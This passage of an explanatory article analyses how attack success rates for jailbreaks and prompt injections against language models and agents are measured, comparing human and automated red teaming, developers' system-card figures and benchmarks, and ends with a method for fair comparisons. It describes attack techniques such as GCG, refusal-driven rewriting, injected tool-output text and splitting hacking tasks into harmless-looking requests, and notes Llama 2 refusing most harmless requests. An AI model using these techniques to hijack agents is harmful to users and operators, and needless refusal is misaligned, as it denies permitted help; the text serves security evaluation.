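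The default settings also affect the comparison. Li and colleagues left out Crescendo, an automated attack that does use conversations, because its code was not yet public. RR uses Circuit Breakers, and Nasr and colleagues reached a 100% success rate against that defence a year later. The test conditions differed, so this doesn't prove that their trained attacker was better than the red teamers, but automated attacks could clearly achieve more than the 8.3%.

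Human attacks were judged more strictly than automated ones. A human attack counted as a success only if the red teamer, a reviewer and finally GPT-4o approved it, while an automated attack needed approval only from GPT-4o and one person. On RR, GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved, so the human success rate would have been about 58% without that last step.

The automated rates may be too high. The published rates correspond to 464 successes in total, the same number GPT-4o flagged before human review. Li and colleagues say that GPT-4o often counted incomplete or irrelevant answers from these attacks as successes. If the table leaves out the human review, human attackers' true lead over automated ones is larger than the table shows.

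Against a fourth defence, CYGNET, human attackers achieved 70.4% of the goals. The 0% rate for automated attacks comes from tests by CYGNET's developers, who may have given the model different instructions, and Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates.

They are also cautious about the other defences, saying that the results are not a one-to-one comparison and do not show that human red teaming is superior. People cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might come out differently. The results are still good support for the narrower conclusion that a low success rate for these six attacks was poor evidence that a model could resist a person in a chat. The automated success rates were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. RR and LAT were nearly level against the automated attacks, but the human success rate was 24 percentage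 points higher against LAT than against RR.

### A crowd against one automated search

Besides running automated attacks on 12 defences, Nasr and colleagues held a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote text that an agent would read in a tool's output, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. Contestants and the automated search faced the same challenge in 29 scenarios, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

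At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios, so the contestants' combined success rate was 100%. The automated search succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), with up to 800 queries in each. Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd beat the search easily, but the best person and the search nearly tied. The best person led by about two scenarios, and the search's results vary a lot from run to run. If a second run had succeeded in three of the nine scenarios that the first one missed, the two runs together would have reached 79% and passed the best person. The best person was the best of only three, and a stronger contestant may have skipped a few scenarios.

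Nasr and colleagues also plotted success against the number of queries, counting the crowd's queries per person. By this measure the crowd looked more efficient than the search. But if 300 people each make 50 queries, the crowd has made 15,000, and the graph shows any success among them as taking 50 or fewer. To match the crowd's number of attempts, the search would need hundreds of independent runs.

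The search had some advantages over the contestants. It could see the filters' confidence scores, while the contestants did not know which defence was present, or whether there was one. The search only had to achieve the malicious task, but contestants scored points only if the agent also finished the user's original task. The comparison counts only the malicious task for both sides, but contestants may have used attempts trying to achieve both.

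### Why most submissions fail

The same contest also produced much lower human success rates. For five defences, Nasr and colleagues report submission-level rates on the same challenge with and without the defence. These are some of the results:

| Defence | Target | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting | Grok 4 | 10.9% | 2.7% |
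| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Protect AI Detector | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Protect AI Detector | GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Most of the published rates are in single digits, although contestants beat every challenge. GPT-5's 0.0% presumably means that successes were so rare that the rate rounded to zero, or that the attacks that worked did not also complete the user's task.

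The defended system had the higher rate in 17 of the 30 pairs. This is probably because the two rates come from different mixtures of people and attempts, rather than because adding a filter made an agent so much easier to hijack.

A success rate pooled across human attackers depends on their skill and on how often each one submits. Nasr and colleagues note that entrants ranged from experts to beginners, and that some may have submitted repeatedly with a script. Suppose 99 contestants each make 50 submissions, five of which succeed, for a rate of 10%. If one more person makes 5,000 submissions that all fail, the rate drops to about 5%, although the system is as vulnerable as before.

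Effort also varied, because contestants chose where to spend their time. Someone who worked on the undefended version first could bring a text they had already tested to the defended one and succeed quickly. If beginners gave up before reaching the defended version, its attack success rate would rise further.

Incentives may have mattered even more. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest working text on each challenge won $200, so contestants who succeeded had good reason to keep submitting shorter versions. A contestant who first succeeds on the 41st submission and then stops has a success rate of 2%. If the same contestant instead goes on to try 20 shorter versions and ten work, the rate becomes 11 out of 61, or 18%. The extra successes result from the prize rules and are weak evidence of how well the defence works.

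In the contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, only 3% of submissions succeeded, but contestants produced every targeted violation on all 22 models.

### People with scripts and people without

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about who is stronger. It analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site run by the security company Dreadnode. In most of the site's 30 language-model challenges, users try to make a model reveal hidden text. The headline success rates are 69.5% for automated approaches and 47.6% for manual ones.

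These rates are per pair of user and challenge. A pair counts as a success if the user ever solves the challenge, however many attempts that takes. Only 1.97% of all attempts succeeded. There were about 6,600 pairs, of which 347 (5.2%) involved automation, although the paper's summary describes this figure as 5.2% of users.

"Automated" here means that a person used a script, so the comparison is between people who used scripts and people who didn't. Of the 347 pairs, 160 were purely automated, and 76.9% of those succeeded. In the other 187, the user worked both by hand and with a script, and 63.1% succeeded. Mulla and colleagues count all of these as automated, so a user who ran a script without success and then solved the challenge by hand would count as an automated success.

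Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, and manual sessions averaged eight. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed 8% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed 99% of the time. The difference in the number of attempts alone could therefore produce a larger gap than the 22 percentage points Mulla and colleagues found.

The number of requests also helped determine which sessions counted as automated. The researchers first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. They trained a classifier on these labels, and the number of requests became its most important feature. Two language models then reviewed the likely cases, and a session counted as automated if either model classified it that way. One model identified 580 sessions and the other 881. The paper gives a final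 total of 868, although accepting either model's classification should give at least 881. A script that solved a challenge in five requests would probably have counted as manual.

The users also chose their own method, and those who wrote scripts were probably more skilled or more determined. In a hypothetical example, 100 people try a challenge. Fifty look around and leave without solving it. Another 40 keep working by hand, and 28 of them succeed. The remaining ten write scripts, and seven succeed. The success rate is 70% for automated work and 31% for manual work (28 of 90), even though determined users succeed 70% of the time with either method. Crucible had many casual visitors. The median user made 18 attempts in total, and 41% never solved anything.

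Mulla and colleagues also point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in five minutes, so scripts appear more often on hard challenges, where they may help most. As a rough check on whether this explains the gap, we can weight the published manual success rate for each challenge by how often users automated it. This gives about 48%, almost the same as the original manual rate of 47.6%. The choice of challenge therefore explains very little of the gap, which could still come from differences in volume, skill and persistence.

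The speed results also need careful interpretation because they include only successes. The median time to a solution was 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation, but many of the quick manual solutions were probably to easy challenges that nobody would bother to automate.

Users who automated their attacks solved a larger share of the challenges they tried, and this held for most individual challenges. But the study can't show that giving a typical user a script would raise that user's success rate from 48% to 70%. To test that, researchers would have to assign the method at random and set the same limit on attempts or time for everyone.

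### Why the studies seem to disagree

The three studies put different things on each side of the comparison:

| Study | Human side | Automated side | Human result | Automated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on LAT | Up to three experts per goal | Six standard attacks combined | 75% | 10% |
| Nasr and colleagues, crowd | Everyone who entered | One search | 100% | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues, best individual | The best of three people | One search | 75% | 69% |
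| Mulla and colleagues | One user without a script | One user with a script | 48% | 70% |

Only the studies by Li and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues compare human and automated attackers. In both, humans led by the most when several people's attempts were pooled, or when people could hold a conversation while the programs had to succeed in one turn. When Nasr and colleagues compared individual people with a single automated search, the search beat two of the three people. This is consistent with the Crucible result, where a typical individual did worse than one who used automation.

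The studies can therefore all be right. A large crowd can find an attack that one run of a program misses, even if most of its members would do worse than the program on their own. The studies also used different targets and tasks, so even comparisons between individual attackers could produce different rankings.

### Human hours and machine queries

Fatigue and hourly pay limit human attackers, while automated attackers are more likely to reach a limit on queries or computing power. *Render Before Reading*, which studies a defence that shows untrusted text to a model as an image, gives some idea of how human time and money translate into attack attempts. Seven experts hired for the study worked for 144 hours at a cost of about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attack texts, of which 386 worked on at least one model.

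That is about 20 submissions an hour and $52 per working text. At this pace, a person would need 40 hours to make the 800 queries that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search. A script making 40 queries a minute, the rate above which Mulla and colleagues labelled a session automated, would need 20 minutes. The script is 120 times as fast, so an equal number of queries gives the person far more time, and equal time gives the script far more queries.

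Which limit is fairer depends on the threat model, as it does for two automated attacks. Researchers could compare human and automated attackers by cost in money, but they would have to record both wages and computing costs. *Render Before Reading* reports the cost of the human work but gives the automated budgets in other units. One automated method had up to 200 trials for each goal and model, and the other produced 225 candidate texts for each model and form of delivery.

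The human success rates in that study also come from pooling. The researchers tried all 386 working texts on each of 42 banking tasks and counted a task as broken if any text worked. With untrusted content delivered as ordinary text, the success rate was 97.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5, 47.6% on GPT-5.4 mini, 19.0% on GPT-5.5 and 14.3% on Claude Opus 4.7. One of the automated methods scored 5.6% on Haiku and 27.8% on GPT-5.4 mini, but on a different set of tasks that included office work. Comparing 97.6% with 5.6% would therefore mean comparing results from different tasks as well as different budgets.

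The combined results are more useful because they indicate what automation added. People broke 20 of the 42 tasks on GPT-5.4 mini. With the automated attacks included, the total was 35 of 42 (83.3%), so automation broke 15 tasks that people had missed. The paper reports that the combined results cover 45 tasks, but the rates for the four models that people attacked correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 42. The automated attacks added nothing on Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. This is little evidence of what automation could achieve, since the researchers never ran an automated search against those two models and only reused texts found on others.

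Human and automated attackers differ in their instructions as well as their query budgets. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compared the instructions that past exercises gave to people and to AI agents. Instructions for people tended to be long and specific to a subject, and usually involved attacking a chatbot through an ordinary chat window. Instructions for agents more often covered harm in general and involved programmatic access to a wider range of systems. A difference in success rates could therefore come from the budget, the instructions, the type of access, or the systems attacked.

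### GPT-Red and the contest entries

Of the automated attackers, GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections, has the largest lead over people. OpenAI reports that it succeeded on 84% of scenarios from a public contest, compared with 13% for people. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain that they replaced each contestant's attack with one that GPT-Red wrote. The target was GPT-5.1, a model from 2025.

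The 13% success rate counts only the attacks that contestants chose to submit. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), contestants held 271,588 chats with agents running on 13 models. They could try an attack in a chat and read the response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but only 3.2% of chats, because people mostly submitted attacks that looked promising.

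OpenAI's 13% therefore looks like the success rate of individual human attacks, not of the crowd as a whole. Its similarity to 12.8% could be a coincidence, though, because the 12.8% covers all 13 models. Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average but don't state how many attempts it includes.

GPT-Red could test drafts on the target before it submitted a final version. If each human attack had an independent 13% chance of success, at least one of 13 attacks would succeed in a scenario about 84% of the time (1 − 0.87¹³). A modest number of extra tries could therefore account for the whole gap in principle, but they probably don't, because GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5, the model it was trained from, when both made the same number of calls to the target. That comparison is good evidence that the training helped. Neither the comparison with people nor the one in *Render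 Before Reading* matched budgets.

In a closer comparison, GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without access to the target and did about as well as the contestants. The contestants averaged four chats per submission across the contest, so GPT-5.5 may have reached a similar success rate with less feedback.

The count of calls also leaves out preparation. OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computation as it uses for reinforcement learning on a recent GPT-5 model, against opponents that included earlier OpenAI models. The contestants had their own prior experience, which nobody measured.

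Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red is not universally better than human red teamers, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise consider manual work critical for finding new weaknesses. A success rate doesn't measure novelty, so it can't show whether humans find attacks that automated attackers miss. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks that their search produced. GPT-Red did produce a type of injection that was new to its developers, though another research group found it independently at about the same time.

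## Comparing models and their developers' reports

People who quote attack success rates often want to know which of two models is safer. Even a test with no attacker in it can rank the models in opposite orders. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests that the company published in September, includes plain harmful requests in seven languages. These are the shares that drew a harmful response:

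| Model | Programming interface, no system prompt | claude.ai website |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 1.5% |

Opus 5 did better without a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. Fable 5.1 did better on the website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error. The amount of reasoning also differed. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, but Anthropic averages results with and without reasoning for models that offer both, such as Opus 5.

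To compare how hard two models are to attack, a tester has to match the system prompt, the amount of reasoning, the goals, the number of attempts, the effort spent attacking each model, any safeguards outside the model, the judge and the date. Filters, for example, should be on for both models or off for both. A company choosing between two chatbots should test each with its usual system prompt and filters, while a researcher studying safety training should remove them from both.

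Safeguards, tasks and query budgets can all change an attack's success rate. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

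### Attacks built for one model and reused on another

An attacker can search for a text that works on the target itself, or can transfer a text that worked on a different model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, tried four attacks on four models, with the same 100 goals and the same judge:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
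| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| A popular template | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Template plus random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

GCG has similar success rates against Llama 2 and GPT-4, but Llama 2 faced a more direct attack. The researchers ran GCG's search on Llama 2 itself, with about 256,000 queries per goal. They couldn't do this on GPT-4, whose weights are secret, so they sent it strings that the search had found on Vicuna. An attacker who could run the search on GPT-4 might succeed much more often than 4% of the time.

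Three of the four attacks make Llama 2 look like the safest model, but the fourth achieved 90% of the goals on it, more than on GPT-4. That attack starts from a hand-tuned template and from strings that had already worked on other goals, and the researchers didn't count the queries used to prepare them. In the test itself, the attack averaged 25 queries per goal on Llama 2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4, so a shortage of queries can't explain GPT-4's lower rate. The uncounted preparation may, however, have helped more against Llama 2.

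Llama 2's zeros also partly reflect a general tendency to refuse. It refused more than 60% of 100 harmless requests on the same topics, compared with 9% for Vicuna.

A comparison that puts equal effort into attacking both models can still mislead if it uses only one kind of attack. For instance, the safety-trained Qwen3 model resisted PAIR better than the original did but resisted GCG worse.

Old attack texts may not distinguish between recent models. In its red-team study of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the Italian institute AI4I (2026) made roughly 50,000 attempts on each model with static techniques such as ciphers and role-play. The confirmed success rates were 0.2% or lower, so a test with only these techniques would have rated both models as almost perfectly safe. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which a helper model rewrote the request after a refusal, usually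 within the first one or two rewrites.

An adaptive attacker can also be more effective against one family of models than another. Anthropic tests its coding agents with Shade, an attacking program that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, which makes it a demanding test for a new Claude model. A comparison with a GPT or Gemini model would be unfair unless Gray Swan also trained a version of Shade against that model's predecessors.

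### What shared benchmarks hold fixed

HarmBench and JailbreakBench remove some of these differences. Both supply a list of goals and a judge. HarmBench adds code for running attacks, and JailbreakBench specifies the system prompts and sets the temperature to zero.

A common list of goals matters because the choice of goals can change the rate a lot. In JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded against Vicuna on 83% of the goals that came from AdvBench, but on only 58% of the newly written ones. (There were just 18 goals from AdvBench, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger.)

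Neither benchmark gives every attack the same budget. HarmBench's default settings differ from one attack to the next. Chao and colleagues put no limits on an attack's settings, since an adaptive attacker has to be free to redesign the method for each defence. Their public leaderboard lists an average number of queries beside each success rate, and in their own tests the averages ranged from 2 to 256,000. Readers can't work out from these figures what the success rates would have been with equal budgets.

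A company can also change its model after a benchmark has tested it. Chao and colleagues published the attack texts behind their results. When they tested the GCG texts on the GPT models again in June 2024, after publication, about 5% succeeded. They think OpenAI had probably patched its systems. The drop was all on GPT-3.5, where 47% had succeeded at first, because the rate on GPT-4 had been only 4%. The benchmark specifies a dated version, GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, so even an exact version name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour a few months later.

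The lower rate doesn't show that GPT-3.5 had become resistant to GCG in general, because OpenAI could have blocked the published strings, or similar ones, without affecting what a new search would find. Someone who compared the old 47% with a newer model's 5% on the same texts might credit the newer model's training for a drop that happened because the texts had been published.

### Several tests in one system card

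Anthropic's September card contains at least five kinds of test that produce something like an attack success rate:

| Test | Attacker | Budget | Unit | Safeguards outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | None | One attempt | Request | Off |
| Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 1,804 fixed texts from contests | 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Scenario | General filters on, injection detectors off |
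| Injection in coding and computer use | Adaptive program | Many attempts per scenario | Scenario | Injection detectors both on and off |
| Help with hacking | Adaptive program | 400 target calls | Task, with an automatic check | On |
| Help with hacking | Hired experts | About 74 hours in total | Working exploit | On |

Someone looking for Fable 5.1's attack success rate could find 5.3% in the first row, 1.0% in the second or zero in the last. For browser agents, Anthropic used a sixth arrangement, in which it generated attacks by testing Claude Opus 4.7 and then transferred them to newer models.

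Anthropic has already replaced this model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9.

VentureBeat's headline about the February card described Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes such numbers. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since published injection rates, but they used adaptive attackers and different query budgets, so neither GPT-Red's 84% nor the DeepMind team's 69% against Gemini 3.7 Flash can be compared with Anthropic's 1.0% for 15 fixed texts.

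### The same benchmark in July and September

Anthropic's own figures can be just as hard to line up. In July, its card for Opus 5 included results from Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. The September card gives results from a benchmark with the same name, for some of the same models and also for 15 attempts:

| Model | ASR@15, July | ASR@15, September |
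|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | not given |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not yet released | 1.0% |

In the July column, Fable 5's attack success rate is about half of Opus 4.8's. Comparing Opus 4.8's 5.5% from July with Fable 5's 6.5% from September would instead suggest that Fable 5 is slightly easier to attack. The figures from the two months are not comparable, even though the developer, the testing firm, the benchmark's name and the number of attempts are all the same.

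Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attack texts to its report, so the July version presumably had 28 scenarios and 1,134 texts. The safeguards also changed, and in September a filter for hacking and biology requests could pass a request to Opus 4.8, which answered in place of the newer model. This happened in 60% of the runs for Fable 5, so most of the answers behind its 6.5% result came from Opus 4.8.

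The switch to Opus 4.8 probably doesn't explain the whole increase. On the July test, a mixture of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would most likely have scored between their separate rates of 2.8% and 5.5%, so the new scenarios and texts were probably harder to resist.

Comparisons within either column are much safer. Opus 5 beat Fable 5 in both months, by nearly the same ratio. Small gaps still mean little. In July, Claude Mythos 5 scored 2.6% and Fable 5 scored 2.8%. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that the Fable and Mythos versions in this series are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the 0.2-point gap must come from those safeguards or from chance.

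### Results at several budgets

Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several model developers, using attacks from public contests. It reports three budgets for each model:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

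The rates grow roughly tenfold from one attempt to 15, but the models' ranking stays the same. Fable 5's rate is about six times Fable 5.1's at every budget. The formula for repeated attempts predicts this when success is rare, because extra attempts then multiply every model's rate by about the same amount.

Models are more likely to swap ranks at larger query budgets, when the attacker has already succeeded in all of one model's weak scenarios but is still succeeding in more of another's. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 swapped ranks in *BrowseSafe++* when the attacker's limit rose from one attempt to 64. CAISI and Gray Swan also measured large increases in attack success rates on earlier Claude agents when they allowed 25 and 100 attempts, so a table that stops at 15 attempts shows little of what a patient attacker could do.

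Fable 5.1's rates are also based on very few successes. Anthropic reports one successful injection in 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered, and four in 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That makes five successes in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.02% to 0.16%.

A few successes can also have a large effect on ASR@15. The 37 scenarios have an average of about 49 attack texts each. If only one text in one scenario ever works, but it works every time, an attacker who tries 15 of the 49 texts has a 31% chance of including it. That adds 0.8 percentage points to the average over all scenarios, so Fable 5.1's 1.0% could come from one or two reliable texts. Most of its successes were in scenarios where the agent operated a graphical interface. ASR@15 was 4.1% in those scenarios, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools.

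Attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered, but this is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that the switch to Opus 4.8 doesn't make the system easier to attack. Most of the requests that went to Opus 4.8 were in coding scenarios, where few attacks work anyway. If attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded about as often even though its scenarios were easier to defend, it may be the more vulnerable of the two models.

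Anthropic reports a one-attempt rate of 0.6% for Fable 5, which is lower than the rate per run both when Opus 4.8 answered (1.13%) and when Fable 5 did (1.43%). The overall rate per run must lie between those two figures. The most likely explanation is that the 0.6% gives each scenario equal weight, while the other two figures pool all the runs and so give more weight to scenarios with many attack texts. If so, all three figures are correct, but the 0.6% is a different kind of average.

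### Claude against its competitors

The September card also compares Claude with models from other companies. After 15 attempts, the most resistant of these was Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's rate was far lower, at 1.0%. Several of the test conditions match, since Gray Swan ran the tests, took the attack texts from the same collection and had every model reason before it answered.

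Other test conditions also differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without Anthropic's injection detectors, but it tested competitors through their public services, which may include extra protection. If they do, the comparison understates Claude's lead over the other models without that protection. Qwen 3.8's average excludes the scenarios with a graphical interface, where the attacks worked best on Fable 5.1, so it may be too low.

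The source of the texts also affects the comparison. Contestants had tailored their attacks to the models in the contests, so Anthropic left those models out. Gray Swan also chose texts that worked on many targets. These steps reduce the bias towards any one model, but a text developed on an older model may still work better on its successor than on a competitor.

These differences probably do not fully explain a ninefold gap, so the gap supports the claim that Fable 5.1 is harder to hijack with 15 recycled texts than Gemini 3.7 Flash is. Attackers who design new texts for each model might find a smaller or larger gap.

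### Counting expert hours

Another way to compare models is to measure how long skilled people need to break them. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to help with hacking tasks and sent it more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

When testers fail to break a model within a time limit, the result gives only a minimum for the average time needed. Suppose experts have the same chance of success in every hour and need M hours on average. The chance that they find nothing in 74 hours is e^(−74/M), which is about 5% when M is 25. An average below 25 hours is thus unlikely, but the result doesn't show whether the average is 30 hours or 3,000. If testers broke another model after ten hours, that single success would suggest that it was easier to break, provided the testers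 were equally skilled and had the same tasks.

The testers and Anthropic also had to agree on what to count. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was an activity its rules permit. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that looked harmless on their own. Six of those produced no working exploit, and four produced one only with help from a second, weaker model. The number of successes is therefore 11 if a suspicious conversation is enough, four if an exploit with outside help counts, and zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone. Zero is the relevant count for this model in isolation, but real attackers can use more than one model.

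### Why publish imperfect figures?

A measurement with a steady bias can still show a trend. Suppose a judge misses a third of successes on every model. If the true rate falls from 6% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 4% to 1.3%. Both measured rates are too low, but they still show the threefold drop. The same reasoning applies to an artificial set of scenarios or an arbitrary limit of 15 attempts, as long as both tests use the same setup. The comparison becomes unreliable if the judge misses a larger share of successes on the newer model.

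Publishing attack success rates also lets outsiders find problems. If Anthropic had written only that its models were "highly robust", nobody could have noticed that the July and September rates don't match.

A developer can mislead readers by choosing which trend to emphasise. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Mythos 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark as the lowest so far. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian laboratory Simula, says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injections, and that Anthropic had reported this and other setbacks quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a model can improve on one injection test and get worse on another. Simula could make its criticism because the card included detailed results.

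An unchanged test also becomes less informative over time. On an older Gray Swan benchmark with 19 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time with one attempt and almost never with 100, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of that model's card. A later model could hardly score lower, so the benchmark could no longer show progress. A developer can also train on a familiar test, deliberately or not, and the measured attack success rate will then fall faster than the real risk.

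Replacing the test solves this, but new results can't be compared with old ones unless the tester runs older models on the new version. Anthropic did so for its automated hacking test. After removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading a grader, it tested Fable 5.1 and three earlier models again, with eight runs each, and found that Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 were about equally robust. The September card also includes results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 on the new version of the injection benchmark, but it leaves out some older models that had since become contest targets, so readers can't compare those models' results across versions.

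## How to run and report a fair comparison

Suppose a tester wants to compare two hypothetical automated attackers on 200 goals against a chatbot available only through its provider. One attacker, Mutator, sends each request many times with small random changes, so its attempts are independent. The other, Rewriter, uses a helper model to rewrite the request based on each refusal.

A comparison needs a testable claim, such as that Rewriter achieves more goals than Mutator for someone who can send the chatbot at most 100 messages per goal. "Rewriter is the better attack" is too vague to test. The quantity to estimate is then the difference between the two attackers' ASR@100. The tester also has to write down the rest of the threat model. Here, both attackers see only the chatbot's text, know nothing about its filters and can't practise on it beforehand. An attempt succeeds if the response gives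 specific, usable help with the request. Before any attack runs, someone should check each goal against the provider's rules and remove any goal that the chatbot could fully answer without breaking them.

Calls to the target are the natural unit for the budget here, because the provider limits and monitors requests. The tester should also record helper calls, tokens and money spent, so that readers with different constraints can redo the comparison.

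Both attackers also have to face the same target, with the same version, system prompt, filters and temperature. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, unless the tester wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, the change triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove. In another, it moves the average score from 67% to 75%.

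### Running the attacks

Before the main test, the tester should run both attackers on a model known to be weak, to check that the code works. Bugs can change the result a lot. *AdversariaLLM* reports that fixing token-handling errors in existing tools raised GCG's ASR by up to 28% on some models, even though the model weights, goals and attack algorithm stayed the same.

Both attackers then get the same maximum of 100 target calls per goal. The tester should alternate between them, so that if the provider updates the chatbot halfway through, the update affects both. The log needs one row for every attempt:

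- the goal, the attacker, the run and the attempt number
- the date, the model version and all settings
- the exact input and the full response
- tokens, helper calls and cost
- any block, warning or refusal by a filter
- the judge's verdict

The exact input matters because some models' standard formatting inserts the current date, which can change the response when someone repeats the test later.

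The tester also sends each unchanged request 100 times, as a baseline for plain repetition. The results might look like this:

| Target calls per goal | Plain request | Mutator | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 8% | 22% | 40% |
| 30 | 13% | 41% | 57% |
| 100 | 20% | 60% | 68% |

A graph of success rate against number of calls would be even better. Someone who expects a ban after ten messages would see that Rewriter leads by 18 points at that point, although the headline difference at 100 calls is only eight.

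### Estimating each point on the curve

Mutator's attempts are interchangeable, so the tester can use all 100 to estimate ASR@10 with the earlier formula, 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k). If c = 2 of the m = 100 attempts at a goal succeed, the estimate for that goal at k = 10 is 1 − (90 × 89) / (100 × 99), or 19.1%.

A more obvious method is to take the observed success frequency, 2%, and calculate 1 − 0.98¹⁰, which gives 18.3%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used the first formula to score programs, shows that this second method gives answers that are consistently too low. The curve flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the answer by less than underestimating p lowers it. The error is small with 100 attempts but large with few. If p is 2% and the tester makes only ten attempts, the second method averages 12.3%, while the first averages the correct 18.3%.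 Biroli used the first formula with 10,000 altered versions of each request.

Rewriter learns from each refusal, so its attempts aren't interchangeable and the tester needs to rerun the whole attack several times. The estimated success rate for each budget is the share of goals achieved within that many calls, averaged over the runs. If Rewriter uses what it learned on one goal against later ones, each rerun has to cover the full list of goals and start with an empty memory.

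The formula works for complete runs because they are interchangeable, even though the attempts within them aren't. If two of five runs achieved a goal, the estimated chance that at least one of two runs would achieve it is 1 − C(3, 2) / C(5, 2), or 70%. But two runs can use up to 200 calls, so this figure belongs at 200 calls on the budget axis.

### How precise the rates are

The 200 goals are a sample, and a different 200 would have given somewhat different rates. For a rate r measured once on each of n independent goals, the 95% interval is approximately

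r ± 1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

Near 50%, that is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 goals and 14 with 50.

Treating Mutator's 20,000 attempts as independent would give a margin of error of only 0.7 points for a one-shot rate near 50%. That is far too small, because 100 attempts at one goal provide little information about other goals. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping made the standard error, which sets the width of the interval, about three times too small on one reading test. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore resamples whole groups. To do this for attacks, the tester draws 200 goals at random from the list, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the attempts at each. The tester then recalculates the curve, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

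Different wordings of a goal also form a group. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that help with illegal tasks, used four versions of each of 44 tasks, for 176 prompts in total. For a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 176 independent goals and 15 with 44. The right figure lies between these, depending on how often the four versions of a task have the same result.

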